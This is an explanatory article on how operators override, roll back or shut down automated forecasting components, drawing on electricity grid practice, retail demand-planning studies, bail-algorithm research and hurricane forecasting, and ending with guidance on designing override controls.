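# Human override and shutdown of automated forecasting components: how responsibility is kept with operators

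## What is an automated forecasting component, and who operates it?

An automated forecasting component is the part of a larger system that turns data into a prediction for people or other software to act on. Electricity grid operators use such components to estimate demand, retailers to order stock, hospitals to flag patients who may get worse, and police forces to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. The output is only a number or a category. It has effects when people or software use it, for example to start up a power plant, send out a lorry or alert a nurse.

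Forecasts are sometimes wrong, so organisations that depend on them give people ways to intervene. A person can change a single forecast (an override), return to an earlier version of the model (a rollback), or take the component out of use (a shutdown). These controls also let people stay responsible for what the larger system does, provided somebody has the authority, time and information to use them.

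### From data to a running power plant

An electricity control room illustrates each step in making and using a forecast. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and many plants need notice before they can generate, so a grid operator must commit plants in advance based on forecast demand. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, describes the day-ahead stage in the draft revision of its *Business Practice Manual Market Operations* (2025).

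Forecasting begins with data, chiefly past demand and weather forecasts. CAISO draws on several weather sources to reduce error. Recent meter readings also need cleaning, and Itron, which supplies forecasting tools, recommends smoothing them so that a momentary spike does not carry through into the forecast for the hours ahead. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, traced most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to wrong input data and acknowledged that some problems could go undetected for more than six months.

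The data then go into a model, which at CAISO is a neural network (a program with many numerical settings that engineers fit to past examples). It estimates demand in each zone for every hour of the next seven days. In post-processing, staff may adjust a zone's figure, for instance to subtract demand that customers have already agreed to cut, and software divides the zone's total among points on the power grid in preset shares.

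The forecast first affects a decision when the software compares it with the supply that the day-ahead market has already scheduled. If the forecast is higher, the software looks for more capacity and may issue start-up instructions to plants that the market had left idle.

The cycle is much faster on the day itself. Under CAISO's *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff* (2026), a run every 15 minutes determines which quick-start plants to switch on or off over roughly the next one to two hours. Another run every five minutes sets how much each plant should generate. The operator reviews the instructions before they go out.

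One forecasting component can also feed another. SEMO's *Short-Term Demand Forecasting* describes an example in Ireland, where a half-hourly demand forecast covering four days is the starting point for a second tool that predicts demand minute by minute for the next four hours. The second forecast is then used in scheduling power plants. An operator who sees an odd number at the end of such a chain may have to trace it back through both tools to find its source.

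### Where a forecast becomes a decision

A forecast estimates what will happen, but a decision commits someone to a course of action and requires judging how serious each kind of mistake would be. Starting an unneeded power plant wastes fuel and money, while failing to start a needed one can leave customers without power. Two competent people could accept the same demand forecast and still disagree about how many plants to start.

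In an automated system, somebody makes that judgement in advance and writes it into the software. CAISO prices a failure to balance supply and demand at $1,000 per megawatt-hour in routine conditions, rising to $2,000 when verified bids or import prices exceed $1,000. That price determines how far the software will go to meet the forecast.

From then on, a small change in the forecast can change how the grid runs without anyone choosing the result. Suppose the day-ahead market has scheduled 29,500 megawatts for an hour and the forecast is 30,000. The software seeks another 500 megawatts. If the forecast were 2 percent lower, it would seek none. Errors of that size are ordinary. In CAISO's *Forecasting Forum* (2026), the grid operator's forecasting staff put the average day-ahead error since May 2026 near 2.3 percent across the areas in its day-ahead market, and called that good performance.

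In California's real-time electricity market, there is almost no separation between forecast and decision. Buyers can bid for electricity a day ahead, but CAISO, the grid operator, accepts no real-time bids for demand in its own area. Instead, it matches supply to its own demand forecast. The deadline for correcting a mistake depends on each plant's start-up time. An instruction to start a plant is advisory as long as a later market run could still start it in time, and binding after that.

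A forecasting tool can in effect make a decision even where a person formally does. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives a British example. In 2017 the police in Durham began to use a tool that rated a suspect's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. When operators rely on a system that heavily, the EDPS recommends that the organisation oversee it as if it were acting on its own. That seems right, because the test should be how often a person's judgement could still change the outcome, whatever their formal role.

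### The people around the component

The **operator** is the person on duty who uses the forecast and has some power to change or stop it. In a control room, this is the shift worker at the desk, who usually did not build the model and may know little about how it works.

The **model owner** is the person inside the organisation accountable for whether the model is fit for use throughout its life. Unlike the operator, who works minute to minute, the owner works over months and successive versions of the model. An undated job notice from the power industry, *Sr. Power Systems Forecaster Specialist*, describes someone who develops and retrains the neural network behind load forecasts that range from five minutes to a day ahead, and who also warns operations staff of weather that could endanger the grid.

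Some organisations put such duties in writing. ISO New England's *Create Demand Forecast* (2023) names one employee as the owner of its forecasting procedure, and records the director of operations' approval and an expiry date. An off-shift forecaster or a designated analyst checks the forecasts daily. Owning a procedure is narrower than owning a model, but anyone with a complaint at least knows whom to contact.

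The **provider** builds or sells the component, and the **deployer** puts it to use. CAISO is a deployer when it runs forecasting software that it describes as widely used across the utility industry. The two roles can overlap. A grid company that buys a neural network and retrains it on local data has done part of the provider's work, and a later fault may lie in the original software, the new data or how the two fit together. Other firms may also supply forecasts, as when wind and solar plants in California send CAISO forecasts of their own output.

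The **manager** sets staffing, targets and procedures. Managers rarely work with forecasts directly, but they determine whether operators have time to question a forecast and what happens to an operator who questions one and is wrong.

### Override, rollback and shutdown

An override changes or rejects one forecast or a series of them while the model keeps running. A rollback replaces the current model with an earlier version. A shutdown takes the component out of use, so people must either use a fallback (a simpler model, a fixed rule or a manual forecast) or work without a forecast. The timings below are typical orders of magnitude and vary with the system.

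| Control | What it changes | How fast it works | Later decisions it touches | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | One forecast or a run of them | Seconds to minutes | Those that use the changed figures | The operator |
| Rollback | The version of the model | Minutes if an earlier version stands ready; otherwise hours or days | Every decision until someone installs another version | The model owner, with engineers |
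| Shutdown | Whether the component supplies forecasts at all | Moments to disconnect, plus the time the fallback needs to start | Every decision until the component returns | The operator in an emergency; otherwise the model owner or a manager |

Grid staff can also leave the forecast unchanged and change a decision based on it. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) treats adjustments to the demand forecast separately from manual orders to a plant and blocked instructions. California's operators have used these adjustments heavily in some periods and hardly at all in others. Only the adjustments override the forecasting component. A manual order corrects one plant's schedule but leaves the faulty forecast in place for every other process that uses it.

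Each control suits a different fault. An override is enough if the model gets a single hot evening wrong. If forecasts went wrong the day after an update, a rollback is the obvious remedy. A rollback would work poorly for the problem that CAISO's forecasters describe with fast-growing large loads. A model fitted to several years of data can forecast too low because most of that data comes from years when demand was smaller, and an earlier version would probably have been trained on even less of the new demand. Operators can add megawatts by hand in the meantime, but the lasting fix is retraining or better data on the new loads. Shutdown makes most sense when nobody knows what is wrong, or when the errors are too large or too frequent to correct one at a time.

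California's system already has fallbacks throughout. If a wind or solar plant that supplies its own forecast fails to send one, CAISO uses the plant's current metered output instead. If the 15-minute market run fails, CAISO uses results from the day-ahead stage or the previous run. If the five-minute run cannot find a workable solution, the operator can manually dispatch plants from a ranked list of those available, although the list doesn't account for transmission limits.

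All of these respond to something missing or broken, but a run with a wrong forecast still finishes on time and produces a tidy set of instructions for the wrong level of demand. A person or a separate check has to notice the error.

### Where the human stands

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. People in quite different positions can do this.

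Under the closest form of oversight, a person approves each output before it takes effect. Engineers often call this "human in the loop". In California, an instruction to switch a power plant on or off goes out only after an operator has reviewed and accepted it. This arrangement offers the best chance of stopping a single error, but it requires an operator's attention for every case.

In a less direct arrangement, called "human on the loop", a person watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong. California's five-minute dispatch formally includes a review of each run. But a run begins only about seven and a half minutes before the interval it covers, and calculation, review and transmission all have to fit into that window, 288 times a day. The operator can't redo the calculations at that pace but can look for instructions that seem out of place, so the review is closer to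 watching than to approving.

People can be even further removed, setting the rules and reviewing totals or samples afterwards. They might cap how far a forecast may move between runs, or examine a month of errors by zone. The EDPS considers sampling practical where there are too many decisions to check individually, but notes that the review happens after the decisions have taken effect, so it cannot prevent the harm it finds, and that mistakes outside the sample may stay hidden. But a monthly review can reveal a steady bias of 1 percent that no one would spot in a single forecast.

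Most organisations combine these positions. CAISO has operators on shift, a forecasting team that reviews day-ahead forecasts daily, and quarterly public reports on accuracy. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still act before the output does damage. That holds for an error visible in one forecast, but a slow drift is more likely to show up in the daily and quarterly reviews.

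### Four senses of responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can mean at least four things, and arguments about automation often switch between them. Suppose a software update mishandles a weather feed, and the demand forecast for a hot evening comes out 2,000 megawatts too low. The operator leaves it unchanged, a food warehouse loses power in the resulting shortage, and its stock spoils.

Responsibility can mean having **caused** the outcome. The update, the low forecast, the operator's inaction and the heat all contributed. This sense implies no fault, and it applies to software and weather as well as to people.

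Responsibility can also mean a **duty attached to a role**. The operator had a duty to review the instructions, the model owner to test the update, and the manager to staff the shift properly. These duties existed before anything went wrong, and a person can carry one out faithfully and still see the harm occur.

Whether an operator deserves **blame** is harder to decide, because it depends on what they knew, could have found out and could have done. If two operators let the same forecast stand, one who had two minutes to decide and no second forecast for comparison has a much stronger defence than one who dismissed a clear warning from the forecasting team.

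Finally, someone may owe **compensation** for the spoiled food. Law or contract can require an organisation to pay even if nobody is found to have behaved badly, as when a manufacturer must pay for damage from a defective product despite having taken care. The warehouse may then recover its money without anyone establishing who should have caught the error. The dispute over "responsibility gaps", harms for which no person can fairly be held responsible, is mainly about blame, so compensating the warehouse would not settle it.

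## When does a human override make a forecast better?

To find out whether operators improve forecasts more often than they worsen them, an organisation has to keep three numbers for each forecast: the model's original figure, the operator's replacement and the actual outcome. Companies that stock thousands of products often keep all three, so much of the evidence on overrides comes from manufacturing and retail. Researchers have also studied judges and weather forecasters, who are useful comparisons because their work differs.

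### Forecast value added

**Forecast value added** is the error of the untouched forecast minus the error of the adjusted one. Suppose a model predicts sales of 100 units, a planner raises the figure to 120, and customers buy 105. The model was wrong by 5 and the planner by 15, so the value added is 5 − 15 = −10. The planner was right that sales would exceed the model's forecast, but raised it by far too much.

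With the same model forecast and the same outcome, other changes would have turned out as follows.

| Planner's figure | Change | Planner's error | Value added | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | −3 | 8 | −3 | Wrong direction |
| 103 | +3 | 2 | +3 | Right direction, too small |
| 105 | +5 | 0 | +5 | Perfect |
| 108 | +8 | 3 | +2 | Too large, but still helpful |
| 110 | +10 | 5 | 0 | No gain or loss |
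| 120 | +20 | 15 | −10 | Far too large |

Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, divide the planner's change by the change that would have made the forecast perfect. Here the ratio is 20 ÷ 5, or 4. An override helps if the ratio is between 0 and 2, which means the change goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the model's error. The researchers class a ratio above 3 or below −1 as a "big loss". A more accurate model leaves less room for a helpful override. If the model is off by 50 units, a planner who guesses the direction correctly can change the forecast by any amount less than 100 units and still improve it, but if the model is off by 5, the change must be less than 10.

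A careless guess is sometimes accurate by luck, so organisations average the value added over many forecasts. This average can be negative even when most overrides improve the forecast. A planner who improves six forecasts by 1 unit each and worsens four by 5 units each has a success rate of 60 percent but a total value added of −14, or −1.4 per forecast.

Whether an override appears to improve a forecast also depends on the error measure. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, showed that many existing measures are poorly suited to judging changes to product-level demand forecasts. Percentage errors, for example, can mislead when sales are low. If a shop sells 2 units against a forecast of 6, the error is 200 percent, and a few slow-selling products like that can dominate the average across thousands of forecasts.

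### Why a less accurate person can still help

A person doesn't have to forecast better than the model to be useful. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 2, and the person's have a standard deviation of 4. Neither forecast runs high or low on average, and the two sets of errors are independent. Now mix the forecasts, giving the person's a weight of *w* and the model's a weight of 1 − *w*. The variance of the mixed forecast's error, which is the standard deviation squared, is

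(1 − *w*)² × 4 + *w*² × 16.

The variance of the combined forecast's error is smallest when the person's forecast has a weight of *w* = 4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 0.2. The variance is then 0.64 × 4 + 0.04 × 16 = 3.2, and the standard deviation is about 1.8, compared with 2 for the model alone. Although the person's errors are typically twice the size of the model's, including their forecast reduces the typical error by about a tenth because some of their errors cancel some of the model's.

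Combining the two forecasts improves on the model alone only if the operator's forecast gets a weight below 0.4. A plain average has a standard deviation of about 2.2, compared with 2 for the model alone. If an operator replaces the model's number with one that reflects only their own independent estimate, that estimate gets a weight of 1 and the typical error doubles from 2 to 4.

Independence is also hard to achieve. A planner who studies the same sales history as the model will tend to miss the same turning points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the person's best weight falls to 0.125, and the combined forecast has an error of 1.94, only slightly below the model's 2. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is zero. In general, the person's forecast should get a positive weight only when the correlation is lower than the model's standard deviation divided by the person's,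 which is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 in this example.

Bias can also cancel the benefit of mixing. Suppose the errors are independent again, but the person's forecasts run 5 units too high on average. With a weight of 0.2 on the person's forecast, the mix runs 1 unit too high on average, and its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) rises to 2.05. A steady bias is easy to correct, though, since anyone who has measured it can subtract it before mixing.

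In practice, planners usually see the model's figure first and then move it. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, work out when this reduces the variance of the error. Call the model's error ε and the planner's change η. The variance of the adjusted forecast's error is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The last term, the covariance, measures how the planners' changes relate to the model's errors. It is negative when planners tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. But every change also adds noise of its own, which the middle term measures. The override improves the forecast only if the covariance is below −½ var(η).

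In the researchers' data from a spare-parts chain, the merchants' changes added a variance of 2,361, so the covariance had to be below about −1,181 for the variance of the error to fall. It was −2,065, and the variance fell by 1,768. The same formula shows how a planner with real inside knowledge can still make forecasts worse by acting on it too strongly or mixing it with hunches.

### What planners' records show

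Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) collected about 66,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer for *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*. All four companies used much the same process, in which software projected each product's sales from past figures, and forecasting, marketing, sales and production staff then met to review the results and agree on the final number.

The manufacturers, which forecast monthly, changed between 61 and 92 percent of their forecasts, while the retailer, which forecast weekly, changed 14 percent in one product group and 8 percent in another. The changes were often large. The manufacturers' increases averaged 57.5 percent and their cuts averaged 21.7 percent, although the medians were much lower, at about 20 and 14 percent. Planners used bad news about demand far better than good news.

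*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) found the same pattern in a much larger pool of data, reanalysing around 147,000 forecasts from six studies within a common framework. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, with some variation between datasets. Increases were more likely to make forecasts worse, while cuts usually helped, especially large ones. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed instead to react to cues that had little or nothing to do with future sales.

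Several things could explain why upward changes improve forecasts less than cuts do. People who plan a sales promotion may be too hopeful about it, and staff sometimes move a forecast towards senior managers' targets. Petropoulos and colleagues also describe planners who confuse a forecast with a stocking decision. If a company wants extra stock to avoid running out, its planner may enter the desired stock level as if it were expected sales, which makes the forecast too high. Planners face less of this pressure when they cut a forecast. They may also cut too timidly, but a cut in the right direction still improves the forecast even if it is too small.

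Most of the software in the 2006 study was simple and did not account for promotions or weather. Planners have less to add when the model is more capable. Naghmeh Khosrowabadi, Kai Hoberg and Christina Imdahl examined 30 million forecasts from an AI system at a large European grocery chain, each for one product in one shop on one day. Planners changed about 5 percent of them. According to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the German logistics university where the study began, only half of the changes improved the forecast, and on average accuracy did not improve.

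Five percent of 30 million is about 1.5 million changes, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The planners often adjusted for discounts or weather that the AI system had already taken into account. They intervened more on expensive products. Large increases, such as doubling a forecast, were often inaccurate, and they were more common than cuts, which were more accurate. But when planners knew about something missing from the system's data, such as a local event or a competitor's move, the chance that they improved the forecast rose above 70 percent.

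*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in China that also covers the effects of time and uncertainty. The trial compared forecasts made with three levels of human involvement, for about 1,888 products that a multinational consumer-goods company supplied to a large online retailer. At the lowest level, people set up the model and then left it alone. At the middle level they stepped in at the main stages of forecasting, and at the highest they took part in every stage.

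In a field experiment, people helped most when the forecast looked far ahead and uncertainty was low, and least when it looked only a short way ahead and uncertainty was high. This may surprise managers, who most want an experienced person when the situation is uncertain. One plausible reason is that people react to meaningless patterns in erratic short-term sales. Over a longer horizon, plans and agreements that the sales data do not yet reflect have more time to affect sales. The researchers compared the groups by matching similar products, so the results depend partly on how good those matches were.

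### When a worse forecast makes more money

Forecast value added counts an error of 15 units the same whether the forecast was too high or too low, but the two errors rarely cost a business the same amount. In the earlier example, the model forecast 100, the planner changed it to 120, and demand was 105. Suppose the shop stocks exactly the forecast amount, earns $40 on each sale, and loses $5 on each unsold item. With 100 items it misses five sales, which costs $200. With 120 it has 15 left over, which costs $75. The planner's value added was −10 units, yet the override saved $125. If each leftover item cost $20, the same override would have lost the shop $100.

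Two field experiments at retailers of vehicle and spare parts measured profit directly, with opposite results. In Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), merchants who overrode a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. In their later experiment with Dayton Steele, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants' overrides increased profitability by an average of 4.92 percent compared with leaving the system alone.

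In the 2020 experiment, merchants overrode the tool by keeping parts in stores where it would have removed them. For each part marked for removal, the company followed the tool in a random 15 percent of stores and the merchant in the others. In the later experiment, merchants instead changed the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which still calculated the stock from the corrected forecast. Merchants could therefore contribute what they knew about demand without having to judge how much stock it justified.

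The range of products also mattered. In 2020, merchants raised profit on products in their growth stage and lowered it on mature and declining ones, and a tool that picks candidates for removal will mostly pick mature and declining products. The later experiment covered 17,476 products, and merchants again did especially well with growing ones. Their changes cut the mean squared error (the average of the squared errors, adjusted for the number of stores) from about 6.0 to 2.4 for growing products but hardly changed it for established ones. Overriding an input instead of a decision seems likely to explain a large part of the gap between a 5.77 percent loss and a 4.92 percent gain, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to say how much.

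The profit gains from overrides were uneven across products. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by the gross margin each had earned the year before. The top tenth produced about two-thirds of the total profit gain, and the top fifth produced nearly all of it. For products between the 10th and 40th percentiles, overrides reduced profit. Leaving those products to the algorithm would have raised the overall gain by roughly a tenth.

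Merchants changed about four in five forecasts for established products, whether margins were high or low. Their changes to high-margin products were larger, averaging 17 percent against 13 percent for low-margin ones, and were also better. It looks as though merchants thought more carefully about the more valuable products.

Overrides also raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, although neither group showed a statistically significant improvement in accuracy. A company that judged its merchants only on forecast value added would have missed some of what they contributed. But if the inventory software already adds spare stock to guard against shortages, a planner who inflates the forecast for the same reason makes the company pay twice for that protection.

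### Judges who depart from the prediction

Company-wide averages can hide large differences between the people who make the overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares individual judges, using bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm there scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial and recommended release or detention, but the judge made the final decision.

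Judges overrode the algorithm for 12 percent of the low-risk defendants it would have released and 54 percent of the high-risk defendants it would have detained, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of a paper it issued.

Measuring whether those overrides helped is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Cases reached judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the misconduct rates across those judges to estimate how defendants below a given risk score would have behaved if they had all been released.

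They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70 percent of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 70 percent whom the algorithm scored as safest. A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one, so holding the release rate fixed separates differences in tolerance for risk from differences in skill at predicting it.

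On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15 percent above the mean rate. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

A court could not have identified the skilled tenth of judges from their CVs, because they were similar to the other judges in demographics, politics and years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They appear to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the others put more on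 demographic factors such as race.

The less skilled judges also reacted to events irrelevant to the case in front of them. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people, but misconduct rates did not detectably change. The skilled judges did not react this way.

These results come from one city and rest on estimates of how detained defendants would have behaved. The researchers found similar results when they used several other estimation methods and definitions of misconduct. They also assume that judges should care only about the risk of misconduct. That is reasonable here because the law rules out other aims, but it would be less safe in a hospital or a benefits office, where a person might have a good reason to override a correct prediction.

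Greater pressure on the judges did little to improve outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election were much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates barely changed, and the judges soon returned to their old habits. Even if most overrides do harm, scrutiny that discourages them in general may not help, because it can remove good ones along with the bad. An organisation would do better to measure each person's record and learn from those who outperform the model.

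### Forecasters and AI weather models

Weather forecasters have long combined models with their own judgement, and hurricane forecasting shows what happens when one model becomes exceptionally good. The National Hurricane Center, the US government's forecasting office for tropical storms, issues an official forecast of each storm's track (the path of its centre) and intensity (its wind strength). Its forecasters draw on many models, and specialists later check both the models' forecasts and the official one against what the storm did.

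During the 2025 hurricane season, a new AI model from Google DeepMind beat the official track forecasts. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported preliminary figures from James Franklin, a retired chief forecaster at the Hurricane Center, in which DeepMind's model ranked first for both track and intensity in the Atlantic and Pacific. It also outperformed the corrected consensus models, which combine several forecasts and had been the benchmark.

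DeepMind's lead over the official track forecasts continued into 2026. It was ahead in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific in Franklin's figures up to 6 September, which Lowry (2026) presented in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. The Atlantic evidence is limited because activity there was below normal, while the Pacific was busier than average (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). But a lead over two seasons and several oceans is hard to attribute to luck.

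For Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, conventional models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore near Destin. However, Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the Hurricane Center's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's did.

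Other AI models have been less reliable. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) described one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that also beat the official track forecasts in 2025 but showed essentially no skill on intensity. A forecaster who relied on it for intensity because it predicted tracks well would have made poor intensity forecasts, so it is useful to know which model to trust for each quantity.

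Value added compares a person's forecast with the one that would have gone out without them. In the middle of 2025 that is unlikely to have been DeepMind's, because the model was new and nobody yet knew that it would finish first. The track figures therefore don't show that the forecasters' value added was negative. The Center's official Atlantic track forecasts also improved, beating their 2020–2024 average at every lead time in 2025, according to a summary by CIRA, a weather research institute at Colorado State University. The Center's intensity forecasts did less well.

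The two sets of forecasts aren't independent either. The National Weather Service, the Center's parent agency, says forecasters began using the new AI systems as guidance during the 2025 season, so some of the model's skill reached the public through the official forecast. One example is Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October. According to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, the official track forecast outperformed nearly all the models, with an average five-day error about half the recent norm. DeepMind's model was as good or slightly better.

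After two seasons, a forecaster who moves a track away from DeepMind's now needs a specific reason, such as an aircraft measurement that arrived after the model run. Routinely blending it with weaker models could make the track worse, as giving too much weight to the less accurate forecast did in the earlier arithmetic. The case for blending remains stronger for intensity than for track.

Forecasters also do work that track error does not measure. The Hurricane Center updates its forecast every six hours during an active storm, and a model can swing sharply from one run to the next. Michael Brennan, the center's director, told Meszaros that people provide continuity between updates and turn a storm forecast into a description of the hazards. If each update contradicts the last, a town may be slow to evacuate even if the forecasts are accurate on average. However, a forecaster who holds back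 a sudden change to keep the forecast consistent will be late when the change is real.

For *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute*, Remes, Køltzow and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 50 duty forecasters in Tromsø, Bergen and Oslo. The researchers distinguish a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches the weather, from its value, meaning how much it helps someone decide. An accurate forecast that changes nobody's plans has little value. Forecasters can add value by checking models against the latest observations and deciding when to issue a warning.

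Before relying on AI models, the forecasters wanted dependable comparisons with traditional models, particularly for extreme weather. They also asked for records, usable during a shift, of how models had performed in similar past situations. The workshops recorded what forecasters believe about their work, which is weaker evidence than measured errors. But the request for past records is sensible, because a forecaster on duty can't tell from an overall average whether the model handles storms like tonight's badly.

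### Conditions for a useful override

The most dependable sign of a good override is **private information**, meaning a reliable and relevant fact that is missing from the model. Psychologists call the classic case a "broken-leg cue". A formula may predict well that someone will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. The grocery planners who adjusted for a discount were using a true and relevant fact, but the AI system's forecast already included it, so they counted it twice. Operators can avoid this only if they know what goes into the forecast.

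**Rare or new situations** also favour people, because a model has few past examples to learn from. The spare-parts merchants did best with growing products, which made up only 3 percent of the range. But rarity alone is not a reason to intervene, and the operator also needs some knowledge of how the event will affect the outcome. The less skilled judges made worse decisions after an unusual event because it was on their minds.

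The third condition is **a large change made for a stated reason**. An override cannot improve a forecast by more than the size of the change, so adjusting 1,000 units to 1,010 removes at most 10 units of error, and it takes someone's time. A large change can remove more error but can also add more, and the grocery planners who doubled forecasts were often wrong. Size is a good sign only when something specific justifies the change. When operators have to state a reason, they must identify that justification, and colleagues can check it afterwards, which is one purpose of a well-designed override control.

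On an electricity grid, an operator might add 300 megawatts to the evening forecast because a steelworks has phoned to say it will restart its furnaces at six. The operator knows about a change that the model doesn't account for, and can estimate how large it will be and when it will start. Another operator might add the same 300 megawatts because last night's forecast was too low. One low forecast is probably noise. If the forecast has been low by a similar amount every evening for two weeks, the model has a bias, and the operator should correct for it tonight and tell the model owner in the morning.

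## How should an override control be built?

An operator who learns by phone that a steelworks will restart its furnaces at six needs a way to enter that information. The control might be a box for a new demand figure, a plus-or-minus adjustment, or a form that also has fields for a reason and an end time. The design determines which errors the operator can correct, how quickly, and whether anyone can later tell if the correction was right.

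### Output, input or settings

The simplest control changes the model's **output**. For example, an operator can raise the evening forecast from 30,000 megawatts to 30,300 and see the result at once, without needing to understand the model. But this doesn't fix the cause of the error. If the model repeats its mistake at every run, the operator must repeat the correction. Any tool that collected the forecast before the correction also still has the old number.

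Changing an **input** suits errors that start in the data. In the January session of its *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026), the grid operator CAISO described how compromised telemetry (remote measurements) from one battery had affected the real-time demand forecast for a whole area. An operator who corrected only the output would have had to guess the size of the error at each run. Once the reading is repaired, the model can recalculate every later hour. But it is hard to predict how a neural network will respond to a changed input, and one mistyped reading can spoil many forecasts, so the screen should show the recalculated forecast before the operator confirms the change.

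An operator could also change the model's **settings**, such as how much weight it gives to recent weeks. This can correct a lasting bias, but it changes every later forecast, so an operator reacting to one bad evening could make thousands of forecasts worse. A model with new settings is in effect a new version, so this control belongs with the model owner, who can test the change on past data first.

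### Replacing the number or nudging it

An override control on a model's output can accept either a new figure or a change to the model's figure. Suppose the model forecasts 30,000 megawatts and the operator expects furnaces to add 300. Entering 30,300 or +300 gives the same result until the model runs again. If a sea breeze then lowers the model's forecast to 29,600, the fixed figure stays at 30,300, which is 700 megawatts above the model's forecast, while the +300 change gives 29,900, which reflects both the breeze and the furnaces.

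Nudging the model's forecast up or down is a better default than replacing it, because the operator usually knows one fact that the model lacks and accepts the rest of the forecast. Replacement makes sense when the whole forecast is suspect, such as when the weather feed stopped at noon, because a nudged forecast would still contain the model's error.

The right unit for a nudge depends on the reason for it. A furnace draws roughly the same power whatever the rest of the grid is doing, so a nudge to account for one should be in megawatts. A percentage may fit better if the operator expects more air conditioning use than the model forecasts, since the effect will rise and fall with demand over the evening.

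### Limits on size and direction

A limit on the size of an adjustment catches slips, such as typing 3,000 instead of 300, and restrains an operator who overreacts. But it could also block a correction on the rare day when the model is badly wrong. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring recorded midday adjustments of 2,500 megawatts or more on 14 and 15 March 2025, when solar output was unusually low and power plants deviated from their schedules. A fixed cap of 1,500 megawatts would have blocked them. It is safer to let the operator exceed the limit after confirming the figure or calling a supervisor.

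A minimum size for overrides can do harm, even though tiny changes achieve little. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011), in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, tested a ban on small adjustments and found that it reduced accuracy. People made fewer unnecessary changes, but they also skipped some useful ones and made others too large. Someone who wants to add 3 percent but can't add less than 10 may well add 10.

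Designers sometimes have reason to let operators only raise a forecast. If a shortage is much worse than a surplus, this prevents the most dangerous mistake, but it also biases the forecast upward. Suppose an operator's hunches contain no information and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 400 megawatts. With a two-way control, they add noise but no bias. If the control accepts only the positive ones and treats the rest as zero, they raise the forecast by an average of 400 ÷ √(2π), or about 160 megawatts.

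### Expiry, reasons and a second person

An **expiry time** prevents a forgotten override from running for weeks. It also deals with double counting. Once the furnaces are running, their demand appears in the meter readings that the model uses and raises the forecast, so the override's extra 300 megawatts counts the same load twice. An override may lapse at a bad moment, perhaps while the operator is busy, but a warning 15 minutes beforehand and a one-step renewal reduce that risk. The system should also count renewals and alert the model owner when the same correction keeps recurring.

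Giving a **required reason** takes an operator a few seconds and can improve the override itself. *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (Goodwin, 2000) reports an experiment in which people made fewer harmful changes to reliable forecasts when they had to ask explicitly to change the number and explain why. A short menu makes reasons easy to count, and a line of free text records the specific fact behind the override. If the menu is long or fits the work badly, operators will pick "other" and type a full stop instead of a reason.

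California's manual orders to power plants show why it is useful to record override reasons in a form that can be counted. In 2025, the energy from orders in which the plant's price was above the market price rose by 116 percent. Because operators log a reason for each order, the Department of Market Monitoring could trace the increase largely to tests of new plants that had not yet begun commercial operation. Without those reasons, the increase could have been mistaken for a sign that operators had lost faith in the market software.

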